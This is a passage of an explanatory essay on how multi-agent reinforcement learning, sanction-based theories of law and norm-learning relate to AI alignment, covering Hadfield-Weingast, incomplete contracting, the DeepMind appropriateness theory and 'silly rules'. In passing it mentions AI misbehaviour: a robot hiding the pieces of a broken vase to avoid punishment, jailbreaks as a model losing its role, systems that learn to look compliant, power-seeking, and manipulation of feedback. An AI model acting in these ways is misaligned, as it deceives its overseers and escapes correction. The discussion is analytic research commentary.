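# Learning and enforcing social norms in multi-agent reinforcement learning as a model for AI alignment

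## Norms, sanctions and agents that learn

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment, and each agent's actions change the conditions the others face. Some researchers use it to study norms, meaning patterns of conduct that hold in a group because members disapprove of or punish departures from them. The simulated agents have to discover from one another's reactions which conduct their group tolerates. Some of these researchers, along with scholars of law and economics, think the work bears on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act as people want them to. Their case rests on game theory and a theory of legal order about as much as on machine learning.

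### Several learners in one environment

A reinforcement learner observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, maps observations to actions, and training gradually shifts the policy towards actions that earned more reward. Nobody tells the learner which action was right. With a single learner, training is fairly stable because the same action in the same situation keeps having the same consequences on average. With a second learner, those consequences change as the other agent learns. For example, a route that was clear early in training can become crowded once the other agent finds it too.

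The standard formal setting is the Markov game, which Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, define in the usual way. At any moment the environment is in some state. Each player *i* gets its own partial observation of that state (a window of the map around its avatar, say) and chooses an action. All the actions together, plus chance, fix the next state, and each player then receives its own reward *r*ᵢ, which may differ from everyone else's. The player's objective is a policy with a high discounted return, meaning the expected value of

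*r*ᵢ(0) + γ *r*ᵢ(1) + γ² *r*ᵢ(2) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, set γ to 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one. So short-sightedness alone does not explain the failures below.

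Those failures arise in independent learning, where each agent trains its own network on its own experience and its objective does not include other agents' rewards.

### Free-riding and failing to start

Take an invented case. Five agents share a river. In each round an agent can clean, at a cost of 1, or stay idle. If at least three clean, the river runs clear and all five gain 3, idlers included. If fewer than three clean, nobody gains anything. What one agent earns depends on how many of the other four are cleaning:

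| Others who clean | Payoff for cleaning | Payoff for staying idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 3 |

The top row shows the start-up problem, where nobody begins to contribute because each agent expects too few others to do so. The bottom row shows the free-rider problem, where an agent gains by letting others contribute. An agent gains by cleaning only in the middle row, where its effort makes the difference between too little cleaning and enough.

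Suppose each of the other four agents cleans with the same probability *p*. Cleaning raises an agent's expected reward only if the chance that exactly two of the others clean exceeds one third, which holds for *p* between about 0.38 and 0.62. Learners that start below 0.38 lose reward by cleaning, so they drift down to no cleaning. Learners that start higher settle near 0.62, where the river is still too dirty in about 28% of rounds and each agent gets roughly 1.5 a round, less than the 2 each would get if all five always cleaned. A fixed division of labour with three cleaners and two idlers would average 2.4, but the idlers would get 3 and the cleaners 2, and nothing in the game determines which agents idle.

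Threshold games of this kind are common test cases. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes one called *Escape Room*, which produces its public good only if enough agents give up reward at the same time. The prisoner's dilemma is a related two-player game, in which *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) distinguishes two temptations, greed and fear. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it, and fear is present when mutual exploitation gives a higher payoff than being the only one to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma has both, and they correspond roughly to free-riding and failing to start cooperating. According to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), independent learners often end in mutual defection in this game unless someone changes their rewards or incentives.

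The river is a simplified version of *Clean Up*, a video-game-like environment where five players eat apples from an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as pollution builds up in a separate river, and they stop growing once it passes a threshold. A player at the river cannot eat. Hughes and colleagues note that, across many papers, self-interested agents that learn from scratch do not cooperate in social dilemmas unless the experimenter modifies the agents. They also had people play *Clean Up*. Human groups kept the river clean when players could identify each other and track each other's contributions, but failed when everyone was anonymous. Artificial agents with an added reward for a good reputation showed the same difference.

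A language model already has a good deal of human sociability, and at first it does better than an agent that starts from nothing, but training can remove this advantage. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves relabelled A and B so that the models would not recognise the game. All of them began above the payoff of steady defection and drifted down to it. In a comparison on one small Qwen model, ordinary training ended at 1.0 a round in each of three runs. A method that takes account of how the agent's moves affect the other learner's prospects reached 2.96, and its agents behaved much like tit-for-tat players, cooperating until the other side defected and then defecting back. However, the method needs access to the other agent's learning signal during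 training, and in the wider experiments two of eight runs still collapsed into greedy play.

In a two-player game, only the victim can punish a defector, but larger groups have other options. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained a language model on collective rewards and tested it at intervals in a public-goods game that was not part of the training. Without punishment, average contributions fell from 81% of the endowment at training step 100 to 31% by step 150, and only partly recovered afterwards. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout. The same model did not seem to need enforcement to cooperate in a fishing game, where it kept close to the sustainable quota at every checkpoint and never used its power to report others.

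### Order that rests on punishment

Some patterns of conduct hold without any sanctions. Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2014), in *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems*, distinguish conventions, such as driving on one side of the road, from "essential norms", such as not littering. When everyone else drives on the left, it is in a driver's own interest to do the same. Carrying rubbish home takes effort whatever others do, so people need some further incentive to do it.

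The account of social order that alignment researchers have taken up comes from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and the political scientist Barry Weingast. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) sets out to show how a group could deter wrongdoing without police. It starts from a classification scheme, a shared division of actions into punishable and not punishable. A court or village elders can supply the scheme, or, if nobody does, members can infer it from what others do and tolerate. Self-interested members then punish the actions it labels punishable. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) defines a normative social order as an equilibrium in which conduct systematically follows the community's evaluations.

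Agents comply almost automatically once violations are reliably punished. Suppose the agents at the river reliably fine any idler 2. Staying idle now yields −2 in the top two rows of the table and 1 in the bottom row, and cleaning is the better choice in every row. Any fine above 1 has this effect. But someone has to impose the fine, and if doing so reduces the punisher's own reward, the same problem arises with punishment, because the punisher alone takes the loss while the whole group enjoys the clean river. A lone punisher may also take that loss and change nothing. Hadfield and Weingast therefore treat punishment as the hard part, whereas most theories of norms concentrate on compliance. They have to explain why members would punish at all and why they would punish the same things.

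The punishment here is third-party punishment, a sanction delivered by someone who was not the victim. It includes mockery, criticism, refusal to cooperate and ostracism as well as force, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that builds on the theory. The essay stresses that the third party follows the group's classification rather than a private sense of injury.

In the 2012 model, a seller deals with two buyers every period and occasionally has a chance to save the cost of proper delivery at one buyer's expense. Each buyer has views about what counts as cheating that nobody else can observe, and can punish the seller only by not buying for one period. As an invented example that fits the model's assumptions, suppose the price is 10, proper delivery costs the seller 4, and money next period is worth half as much as money now. If only the cheated buyer stops buying,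 the seller saves 4 by cheating and loses a profit of 6 next period, which is worth 3 today, so cheating is profitable. If both buyers stop, the loss is worth 6 today and cheating is unprofitable, so deterrence depends on the buyer who wasn't cheated also refusing to buy.

The buyers cannot coordinate on private views, so they need a public scheme that both of them and the seller can consult in advance. No buyer will support just any scheme. Let *V* be the value of proper delivery to the buyer, *P* the price, θ the chance per period that an undeterred seller cheats this buyer, δ the discount factor, and *r* the share of those cheats that the public scheme also condemns. A buyer who is sure that the other will join gains from joining the boycott when

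δθ*rV* ≥ (1 − δ)[(1 − θ)*V* − *P*].

The bracketed term is what the buyer gives up by not buying for one period. With *V* = 16, θ = ¼ and the numbers above, the condition becomes *r* ≥ ½, so the scheme must classify as wrongful at least half of what this buyer privately regards as cheating. The required *r* is higher if the buyer has doubts about the other buyer.

### Why anyone pays to punish

The inequality assumes that boycotting deters cheating from then on. It doesn't explain why a buyer would accept a further loss by boycotting, since by the time the buyer has to decide, the cheating has already happened and the first loss can't be recovered.

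One explanation is that people have a taste for punishing violations. In laboratory experiments, people pay to punish strangers who break norms, apparently out of anger. But Hadfield and Weingast point out in the 2012 article that it is hard to explain how such a taste could have survived evolution, since members who leave the punishing to others enjoy the same order with less of the burden. Another explanation is that punishing is itself a norm, so people who let violations pass are punished too. This requires no special psychology, but someone must punish the non-punishers, someone else must punish those who fail to do that, and so on. These higher levels of punishment may add little burden if people rarely shirk.

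Hadfield and Weingast prefer a third explanation, that punishment is a signal. If a buyer lets a violation pass, the other two players conclude that the public scheme no longer suits this buyer. From then on nobody expects a joint boycott, and the seller cheats freely. Joining one boycott, despite the sacrifice, keeps the arrangement going. The logic is sound, but it depends on there being only two buyers, both of whom are indispensable. In a large group, one abstention reveals little and the order survives it, so the reason to punish weakens as the group grows. An evolutionary model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, which the 2012 article discusses, handles large groups better. In it, each punisher's burden shrinks as more members join, and potential punishers can signal their readiness before committing to act. Hadfield and Weingast also claim only that their kind of order can sustain itself,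 not that a group without one would develop it, so the question of how such an order begins is still open.

None of this settles the matter for human beings, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls an open question. The essay finds the theory useful for AI because it assumes only that members pursue their own ends. Programmers can apply it to a Markov game with few changes. Vinitsky and colleagues designate certain events as sanctions that all agents recognise, much as drivers recognise an angry horn. When another agent is within range of an agent's "zapping" beam, firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval. A norm is then a classifier that each agent can learn from the record of such events. The experimenters build in the motive to punish.

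### The single-principal picture

The usual account of alignment involves only an AI system and its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Developers first have to establish what the principal wants, using explicit instructions, a written list of principles, or by inferring it from people's ratings of the system's answers. Then they have to get the system to do it reliably, including in situations that nobody tested and when nobody is watching. This approach makes clear who answers for the system's conduct, and it directs attention to dangers that would exist in any society, such as a system with hidden aims. Its critics in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay consider the current methods worth pursuing, and object mainly that no set of instructions, values or laws can settle in advance every choice an autonomous agent will face. A defender can reply that a good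 assistant asks when it is unsure, and that most principals want their assistants to respect local rules anyway.

Under the rival proposal, an aligned AI system learns, follows and helps enforce the norms of the society it acts in, rather than serving a single principal.

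## Alignment as appropriate conduct in a society rather than service to one principal

The proposal has two main versions. Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell keep the idea of a principal and ask what fills the gaps in the principal's instructions. A group of researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, would rather drop the idea of alignment and ask how people who disagree can live together, with AI systems among them.

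### Unstated terms

In economics, a complete contingent contract fixes a worker's reward for every action in every situation, but nobody writes such contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function is the machine counterpart of a contract and has gaps for much the same reasons. Designers can't think of every situation, and at some point working out the ones they do think of isn't worth the effort. Some of what they care about is too hard to describe or measure for a court to check or a learning algorithm to optimise. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a contract that looks finished can have gaps. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

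On this view, misspecified rewards are routine, and better engineering will not eliminate them. Rewarding the measurable parts of a task more precisely can even do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this point from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who give the example of a teacher who is paid by test scores and therefore drills pupils for the test and neglects whatever it doesn't measure. Similarly, it is easy to reward a self-driving car for speed but hard to reward it for letting other drivers merge. A strong reward for speed can therefore make the car less likely to let them in, and a weaker one may produce better driving overall.

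Their main example of a gap comes from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on accidents in machine learning. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After it is deployed, someone puts a vase of water in its path, and the robot, which earns reward only for boxes, knocks the vase over. A human worker paid only by the box would walk around the vase. Her written contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or harm her reputation, and would probably feel ashamed. Lawyers would say that her contract has an implied term. Courts and customs supply it, and she and her employer could both count on that when they made the deal.

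A general rule against breaking things would not work as well. If the boxes hold supplies for trauma patients and there is no time to go around the vase, nobody cares whether it breaks. But breaking it may matter if the vase is sacred and the patients themselves believe that doing so will anger the gods and hinder their recovery. The worker handles such cases, as far as anyone can, by predicting what the people around her would condemn, and she can ask a lawyer when she can't tell.

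Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a robot to have the same skill, along with something that plays the part of shame, since dismissal and a bad reputation don't hurt a robot. They propose that it attach a cost to any action it expects the community to judge wrongful. They give no formula, but the simplest one would be

*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *w* *q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward the designers wrote, *q* is the predicted probability that the community would judge action *a* wrongful in situation *s*, and *w* sets how much that counts. With invented numbers, say the robot moves 10 boxes an hour if it goes straight through and 8 if it goes around, at one point per box, and *w* is 20. It then goes around whenever *q* is above 0.1. For an ordinary vase in someone's home *q* might be 0.9, so going straight through is worth −8 and going around is worth 8. In the emergency *q* might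 be 0.02, and going straight through wins by 9.6 to 8.

The proposal leaves the choice of *w* to the designer, and that choice can change what the robot does. If *w* were 2, the robot would smash the vase in the home too, for a score of 8.2 against 8. Communities also condemn some acts more harshly than others, so the robot would need to predict severity as well. *q* refers to how people would judge the act, whether or not they find out about it. If the robot minimised only its chance of punishment, it could do so by hiding the pieces.

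Learning a society's norms is a different task from learning people's preferences, which most research on learning from human feedback attempts. A norm is a lasting pattern in how a group reacts, whereas a preference belongs to one person and, as it appears to others, may already reflect that person's guess about the group's reactions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on such outside norms, but they support this only by analogy with contracts, not by experiment. The analogy explains why gaps arise better than it explains how a machine would fill them, because a human worker comes to the job after a lifetime of being praised and scolded.

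### What makes conduct appropriate

The DeepMind group's theory is mainly about people. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) use "appropriateness" for the standard for how members of a community should act, speak and dress in a given context. They want to explain why this standard depends on context, is often arbitrary in content and sometimes changes fast, why people usually follow it without thinking, and how sanctions relate to it.

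Appropriate conduct depends on context, including the situation, the culture and the roles of the people present. Someone may joke about his own father's failings, but a friend who agrees too heartily breaks a norm. Similarly, a tech-support app and a comedy-writing app could run on the same language model, but a user who opens the comedy app has accepted jokes that would be out of place in the tech-support app.

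They call the standard "arbitrary" because it rests on how people respond to conduct. If everyone stopped treating something as inappropriate, it would no longer be inappropriate, although no individual can make that change alone. Arbitrary norms can still matter enormously to the people who hold them. Religious dissenters once accepted persecution rather than change the number of fingers they used to make the sign of the cross.

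The 2024 paper uses two stories from the philosopher Peter Railton to show that people follow most norms automatically. In the first, two colleagues chat as they steer through a crowd of students on the way to their classes, and it doesn't occur to either of them to mention the younger one's pending promotion. In the second, the older colleague, Martha, is stuck overnight in Dallas. She phones an old friend without hesitating, stays at the friend's home, and doesn't think of reading the diaries on the bedroom shelf. Had she been stuck in Tokyo, she would have had to consider whether calling her old classmate there would please him or oblige him to entertain her. People reason about norms mostly in unfamiliar situations, and an AI system used in many countries and trades would often be in such situations.

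In this theory, a sanction is any word or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. Most sanctions never reach the person they concern. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister is unaffected, but the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers. Leibo and colleagues count conduct as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternatives. The convention has to hold among strangers as well as within a family or a circle of friends.

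### How an agent decides

To explain how individuals make decisions, the DeepMind group adopts an idea from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. A person acts as if answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in this kind of situation? The group models this by supposing that people have something in their heads that works like a language model, which continues a pattern in the most likely way.

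*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice sees an apple and a banana. The model writes this observation into a working text, adds memories that seem relevant, such as that Alice is hungry and likes apples, and predicts what she does next. She probably eats the apple. If her memory also holds a friend's request to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden has the same effect, and would come up in many more situations. If there is a plate instead of the banana, she needs no memory to stop her from eating it, because the network's weights already encode that people don't eat plates.

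The network gives a probability *p*(*a* | *c*) to each action *a* in a context *c*, where *c* is the working text so far. A sanction is a piece of socially supplied information *s* that reverses the ranking of two actions, so that *a*′ is more likely than *a* without *s* but less likely than *a* once *s* is in the context. This definition does not use reward. In the earlier river example, a fine of 2 worked by lowering an idler's payoff. Here a fine would work mainly because everyone who sees or hears of it would learn what the group does not accept.

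The same account distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. An explicit norm is stored in memory and affects behaviour only when recalled. Enough repetition encodes it in the weights, making it implicit. When the two kinds conflict, Leibo and colleagues expect people to follow the implicit norm. They compare this to the finding that changing a language model's weights produces a desired behaviour more reliably than an instruction in the prompt.

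### What the 2026 paper changes

The 2024 paper follows its long account of people with a much shorter part on AI products and how to govern them. The 2026 paper sets out the theory separately, without that part, and challenges rational-choice theory, which explains norms by assuming that individuals maximise a reward or utility. The paper's central claim is that rationality is itself a norm. Some communities teach and enforce a procedure of listing one's options, working out the consequences of each and choosing the one with the highest expected value. Journals reject papers by economists who ignore this procedure, and managers who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis get into trouble.

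Hadza hunters make very effective bows, but researchers who interviewed expert bow makers found that the makers didn't know about some of the trade-offs in bow design. Most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". This fits people who apply inherited practice better than people who work out the design themselves.

Leibo and colleagues also claim that their theory is simpler than rational choice because it needs only pattern completion. Rational choice needs a maximising mechanism and, for each application, a utility function that the modeller supplies. This comparison seems to understate what their theory assumes. A network trained on a culture's writings contains a great deal of information, including most of the norms the theory is supposed to explain, and they concede that the theory explains less about how culture began. It's also hard to see what conduct the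 theory would rule out, since the same network maximises profit when its context contains that goal and follows custom when it doesn't.

If the theory is right, though, an AI system built on a language model would behave well because it predicts that a system in its role behaves well, and it would misbehave when something changes the role it takes itself to have. The 2024 paper describes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) in roughly this way, as cases where the model forgets which role it is meant to play.

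### Against rational convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make the political argument most clearly in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. The title adapts an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing a quilt than getting a clearer view of something true and deep. They argue against what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free of bias and coercion, would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. The clearest example is "coherent extrapolated volition", a goal that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for a superintelligent system, which would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster,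 were more the people we wished we were".

The argument starts from the premise that convergence is an optional axiom. Geometers can keep Euclid's axiom about parallel lines or replace it, and they get a consistent geometry either way. Leibo and colleagues suspect that a theory of AI safety could likewise drop convergence and still be workable. This wouldn't show that convergence is false, since a theory can do without an assumption that is true.

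They then argue that the axiom is doubtful because many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. People also disagree about what makes an argument good. Some trust repeatable experiments, others deduction, a sacred text or the wisdom of elders, and there is no neutral way to choose between these standards. People can't easily tell which of their own rules other cultures share, because breaking a purely local rule brings the same disapproval as breaking one that cooperation depends on.

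The observed disagreements are evidence about actual conditions, but the axiom concerns ideal conditions, which nobody has observed. The point about standards of argument is more fundamental, and Leibo and colleagues take it far enough that they don't assume convergence even on questions of fact. But they also distinguish disagreements that better information might settle from those that come from incompatible values or worldviews. Their conclusions about AI depend only on the second kind, so a reader can accept them and still expect people to converge on facts such as the boiling point of water.

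The next premise, that societies hold together without agreement on values, is the best supported. Legislators with opposed views pass laws by following shared procedures. Some people accept unwelcome court rulings because they see the court as legitimate. Others comply out of self-interest or habit, or because the state forces them to, as when the US government enforced school desegregation. But someone who believes that people's values will eventually converge can accept all of this, because people may need courts in the meantime, even if agreement is centuries away.

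So the argument also needs the premise that acting on the axiom does harm. Developers who think they are approaching the one correct answer will tend to treat people who object as mistaken, and building that answer into widely used systems imposes it on those people. Leibo and colleagues fear that this would lead to resistance and loss of trust, and eventually to social instability that would make advanced AI harder to manage.

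Leibo and colleagues extend their case against value convergence even to the goal of preventing human extinction, which everybody seems to share. Any concrete plan raises the question of which present sacrifices are acceptable and who makes them. Countries and firms may hold back for fear that others won't join (the start-up problem), or leave the sacrifices to those who do (the free-rider problem). Leibo and colleagues think alignment researchers have put too little work into these problems. This seems right, but it's an argument for more work on coordination and doesn't depend on rejecting convergence, since two countries with identical values can still free-ride on each other.

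They conclude from these premises that AI designers should treat disagreement as permanent and aim to manage conflict. They argue that this isn't relativism, because researchers can rigorously study which ways of settling disputes work even if the content of norms varies. Deciding what to do about a community whose settled norms are cruel is harder.

### The four principles

Leibo and colleagues draw four design principles from the argument. The first is contextual grounding, which means giving a system the information that people use to judge a situation. A chatbot usually doesn't know who is talking to it, why, or whether the user is in a library or a casino, so its developers make it bland enough for the strictest setting. Helpful information, such as the user's region, role or age, is often private, and according to the 2024 paper, models that use it can easily learn to discriminate.

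Under community customization, the groups that use a system shape its norms, within limits the wider society sets. In the 2024 paper's example, a company provides a general base model and others make their own copies. One developer adapts a copy to write comedy for audiences in a religiously conservative country, another does so for audiences in a liberal one, and a third builds an assistant for kindergarten teachers.

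Continual adaptation means the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release. Leibo and colleagues regard sanctions as an interface that both people and machines can use. Polycentric governance, a term from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, divides authority over a system's conduct among users, developers, platforms and regulators, each with a defined role.

The principles depend on the argument to different degrees. Even someone who expects all rational people to agree eventually would want a chatbot to take into account whether it is being used in a library. Customization and divided authority depend on the argument much more, because they let two communities keep incompatible standards indefinitely.

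### Where the two versions differ

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account still includes a principal. Somebody hires the robot to carry boxes, the reward function expresses that task, and the community's norms add the terms that the principal forgot. In the DeepMind group's account, the community's standard comes first, and a user's wishes count within the limits it sets. The 2024 paper gives the example of an assistant whose owner has taught it racist slurs, and says that once it talks to other people, whether its conduct is appropriate depends on the norms of their group.

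The two versions also differ on motive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add a penalty to the reward, which the robot still maximises. Leibo and colleagues want to explain conduct without reward, and they list Hadfield and Weingast's 2012 model of law among the rational-choice theories they hope to replace. But they still take from Hadfield and Weingast the idea that sanctions must follow a shared classification of conduct. One can therefore accept that idea without deciding whether people weigh penalties or complete patterns. The simulations of learning agents mostly use rewards.

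In 2018, how a machine could predict what a community would condemn was an open research problem. The 2024 paper holds that language models already have much of the common sense this requires, such as knowing that a stray phone probably belongs to someone and a sweet wrapper doesn't. Later experiments test the extent of that common sense.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present their work as alignment research, but they are closer to the DeepMind group on values than that group's criticism of alignment research might suggest. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that individual preferences alone do not add up to a coherent social goal. Someone has to make collective judgements about which values to pursue, and any choice will be misaligned with some people's values.

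### Does alignment research assume one shared objective?

The charge fits coherent extrapolated volition best, but imperfectly, because Yudkowsky's definition covers only cases "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and so allows that people's idealised wishes might conflict. The better objection, which Leibo and colleagues also make, is that coherent extrapolated volition ranks an imagined agreement above what people now say they want.

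Much alignment work has a more modest aim. Under Paul Christiano's definition, which the 2024 paper cites as the usual one, an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. This doesn't require principals to agree with each other, so two opponents can each have an aligned assistant even if the assistants argue forever. Leibo and colleagues reach the idea of a shared objective by extending this picture from one principal to a whole society, but people can accept the modest view without accepting the extension. However, the modest view leaves out what the two assistants should do when they meet, which is the question the DeepMind group starts from.

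The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the task of alignment is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to find the true ones. This already addresses lasting moral disagreement. Leibo and colleagues grant that Gabriel's account is closer to their own, since it lets a system refuse a user's immoral request. They reply that talk of alignment still tends to suggest a society united by some core objective, and that research would go better without this connotation. Their objection is to the word "alignment", and it doesn't show that Gabriel's account assumes such an objective.

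Another line of work, pluralistic alignment, starts from the fact that people disagree. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds. A model might present the range of reasonable views on a question, adapt to each user's perspective, or vary its answers in the proportions in which a population holds them. Other researchers have built systems for finding compromises. In one study, participants in a small economic game voted on ways of redistributing the proceeds. The researchers trained a network to predict the votes and used it to search for a popular policy. The resulting policy won a majority among new participants. In another study, a language model drafted a statement of a group's position and revised it after members criticised it.

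Leibo and colleagues answer that all these methods gather preferences from many people and combine them into one choice for a single system. They think it matters more whether people regard the way of choosing as legitimate, and that the problem shrinks when people can pick from many systems. Their description fits the voting study well, but not a model that adapts to each user, since such a model doesn't combine preferences. The paper itself notes that such adaptation amounts to personalisation. Choice among systems also helps only the person choosing. As Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, some people will be outraged that other people's apps exist at all, and tolerating a group that a larger group finds unacceptable is harder than tolerating one odd individual.

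Alignment research as a whole is therefore not limited to serving one principal. But most of it can still be criticized for focusing on one system at a time, even when its designers consult many people, and for paying little attention to how several systems and their users might hold one another to account.

### Reliable aims

The other half of alignment is getting a system to pursue the aims its developers chose, and disagreement about values has no bearing on it. Parents may never agree on whether a school's AI tutor should discuss religion, but they all need the tutor to follow whatever policy the school adopts, including when no teacher is watching. Lasting disagreement is a reason for different schools to have different policies, but not for tolerating a tutor that ignores its school's policy.

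The four principles also require reliability. Customization is of little use if the customized behavior disappears in unfamiliar situations, and continual adaptation is dangerous in a system that learns to look compliant. The 2018 version requires reliability too, because a penalty for wrongful acts restrains a robot only if its training made it take the penalty into account.

One of several replies from Leibo and colleagues is that even the best technical effort will always leave some gap between what people want and what developers can encode, so society should prepare to absorb it. On this reading, their programme complements technical alignment. But in the same paper they also call the elimination of power-seeking drives in individual systems potentially intractable, and argue that the effort should shift towards institutions that prevent any one system or coalition from dominating. The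 argument from disagreement doesn't establish whether institutions would have the power to restrain a system much more capable than the people who run them.

In response to the worry that a powerful system might manipulate the feedback it learns from, they say designers should build decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger under attack, but they don't describe one. They also leave the fundamental safety guardrails to the company that provides the base model. Those guardrails have to hold in every copy, regardless of local norms or further training by others. The company therefore still faces the single-principal problem of deciding what the model must do and making it comply, though with fewer instructions.

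## What arbitrary rules do for a group that enforces its own norms

Groups punish many kinds of conduct that do nobody any material harm. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls the rules against such conduct "silly rules" and contrasts them with important rules, where one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else. A speed limit is important because a driver who keeps to it makes an accident less likely for everyone nearby. A dress code that requires a head covering is silly in this sense, because a bare head may offend people but does them no material harm. The people who keep silly rules often care about them a great deal.

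The main example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Ethnographers found that Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, and carry far more than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows, used nine, and shot most of their game with a shotgun. They use only dark feathers on their arrows, and they smoke every part of an arrow over a grill. Smoke may harden the shaft, but it seems to do nothing useful for the feathers.

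An AI system that learned arrow-making by watching Awá men and inferring their goal might well conclude that they wanted an arrow that flies straight, and leave the feathers unsmoked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the system would then be violating Awá norms. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and fire and cooking with masculinity and divinity. One man uses bright feathers and makes his arrows 2.3 metres long, while everyone else's are at most 1.7 metres. People mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. This suggests that the practices are rules and not just habits, although the ethnographers call his arrows "another sign" of his estrangement, so the arrows may not have caused it.

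Enforcing rules takes effort, so it is puzzling that societies have so many "silly rules" that protect nobody. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, mention two existing explanations. Silly rules may be an easy way to signal group membership, which helps members recognise whom to cooperate with. They may also survive because people can't tell which of their inherited practices matter. For example, many cultures that depend on maize soak it in an alkaline solution before eating it, which prevents long-term damage to health, but often nobody there knows the reason. Dropping a practice because it looks pointless is therefore risky. Köster and colleagues accept that both explanations are partly right, but they think a society would still do better to limit its silly rules, which societies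 don't seem to do.

Work published between 2018 and 2022 added two more explanations, both about enforcement. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield argue that silly rules help members learn whether their group punishes violations at all, while Köster and colleagues argue that such rules give members practice in punishing.

### A game of staying or quitting

The information model builds on Hadfield and Weingast's account of a group that relies on its members to punish violations. Members know all the rules but don't know how many of the others will enforce them.

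Each interaction involves two group members and an outsider, the "scofflaw". A random draw determines which rule applies, which member is the potential victim and which is the bystander. Some members are punishers, who always act against a violation when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. Punishers signal in advance that they are punishers, which lowers their payoff by a small amount *c* in every interaction. The scofflaw complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the scofflaw complies and loses 1 when it doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way.

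Before each interaction, a member can leave the group and receive a payoff of 0 from then on. A member who leaves has no reason to return, because they learn nothing new about the group while outside it. If θ is the share of punishers, the victim's expected payoff in an important interaction is θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1. So if signalling doesn't reduce payoffs, the group is worth staying in when more than half its members are punishers.

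The density *d* is the probability that a silly rule governs an interaction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that silly interactions come on top of the important ones and don't displace them. At *d* = 0.9 a member goes through ten interactions, one of them important on average, in the time that a member of a group without silly rules goes through one. To keep the comparison fair, the model has to discount the future less per interaction when interactions come faster. If γ is the discount factor without silly rules, the adjusted one is

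γ_*d* = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and *d* = 0.9, the adjusted discount factor is 0.999. Let *E* be the expected payoff of one important interaction. Without silly rules, a member who stays forever can expect a total of *E*/(1 − γ) = 100*E*. With them, only a tenth of interactions are important, and the total is 0.1*E*/(1 − 0.999), also 100*E*. Silly rules therefore leave the expected total from important interactions unchanged and affect only how much members learn and how often punishers give up payoff to signal.

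If signalling is free, more silly rules are better. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield show that the value of perfect information goes to zero as *d* approaches 1. This value is how much more a member could expect to gain if it knew θ from the start than if it had to learn θ along the way. The proof considers a member that stays for 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions and then decides permanently. At *d* = 0.99, it sees 10 bystanders before deciding, with an expected 0.1 important interactions among them. At *d* = 0.9999, it sees 100, with an expected 0.01 important interactions. As the density rises, the member's estimate of θ becomes arbitrarily accurate while the risk it takes to get the estimate approaches zero. The best strategy must do at least as well as this simple one.

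### How much one bystander reveals

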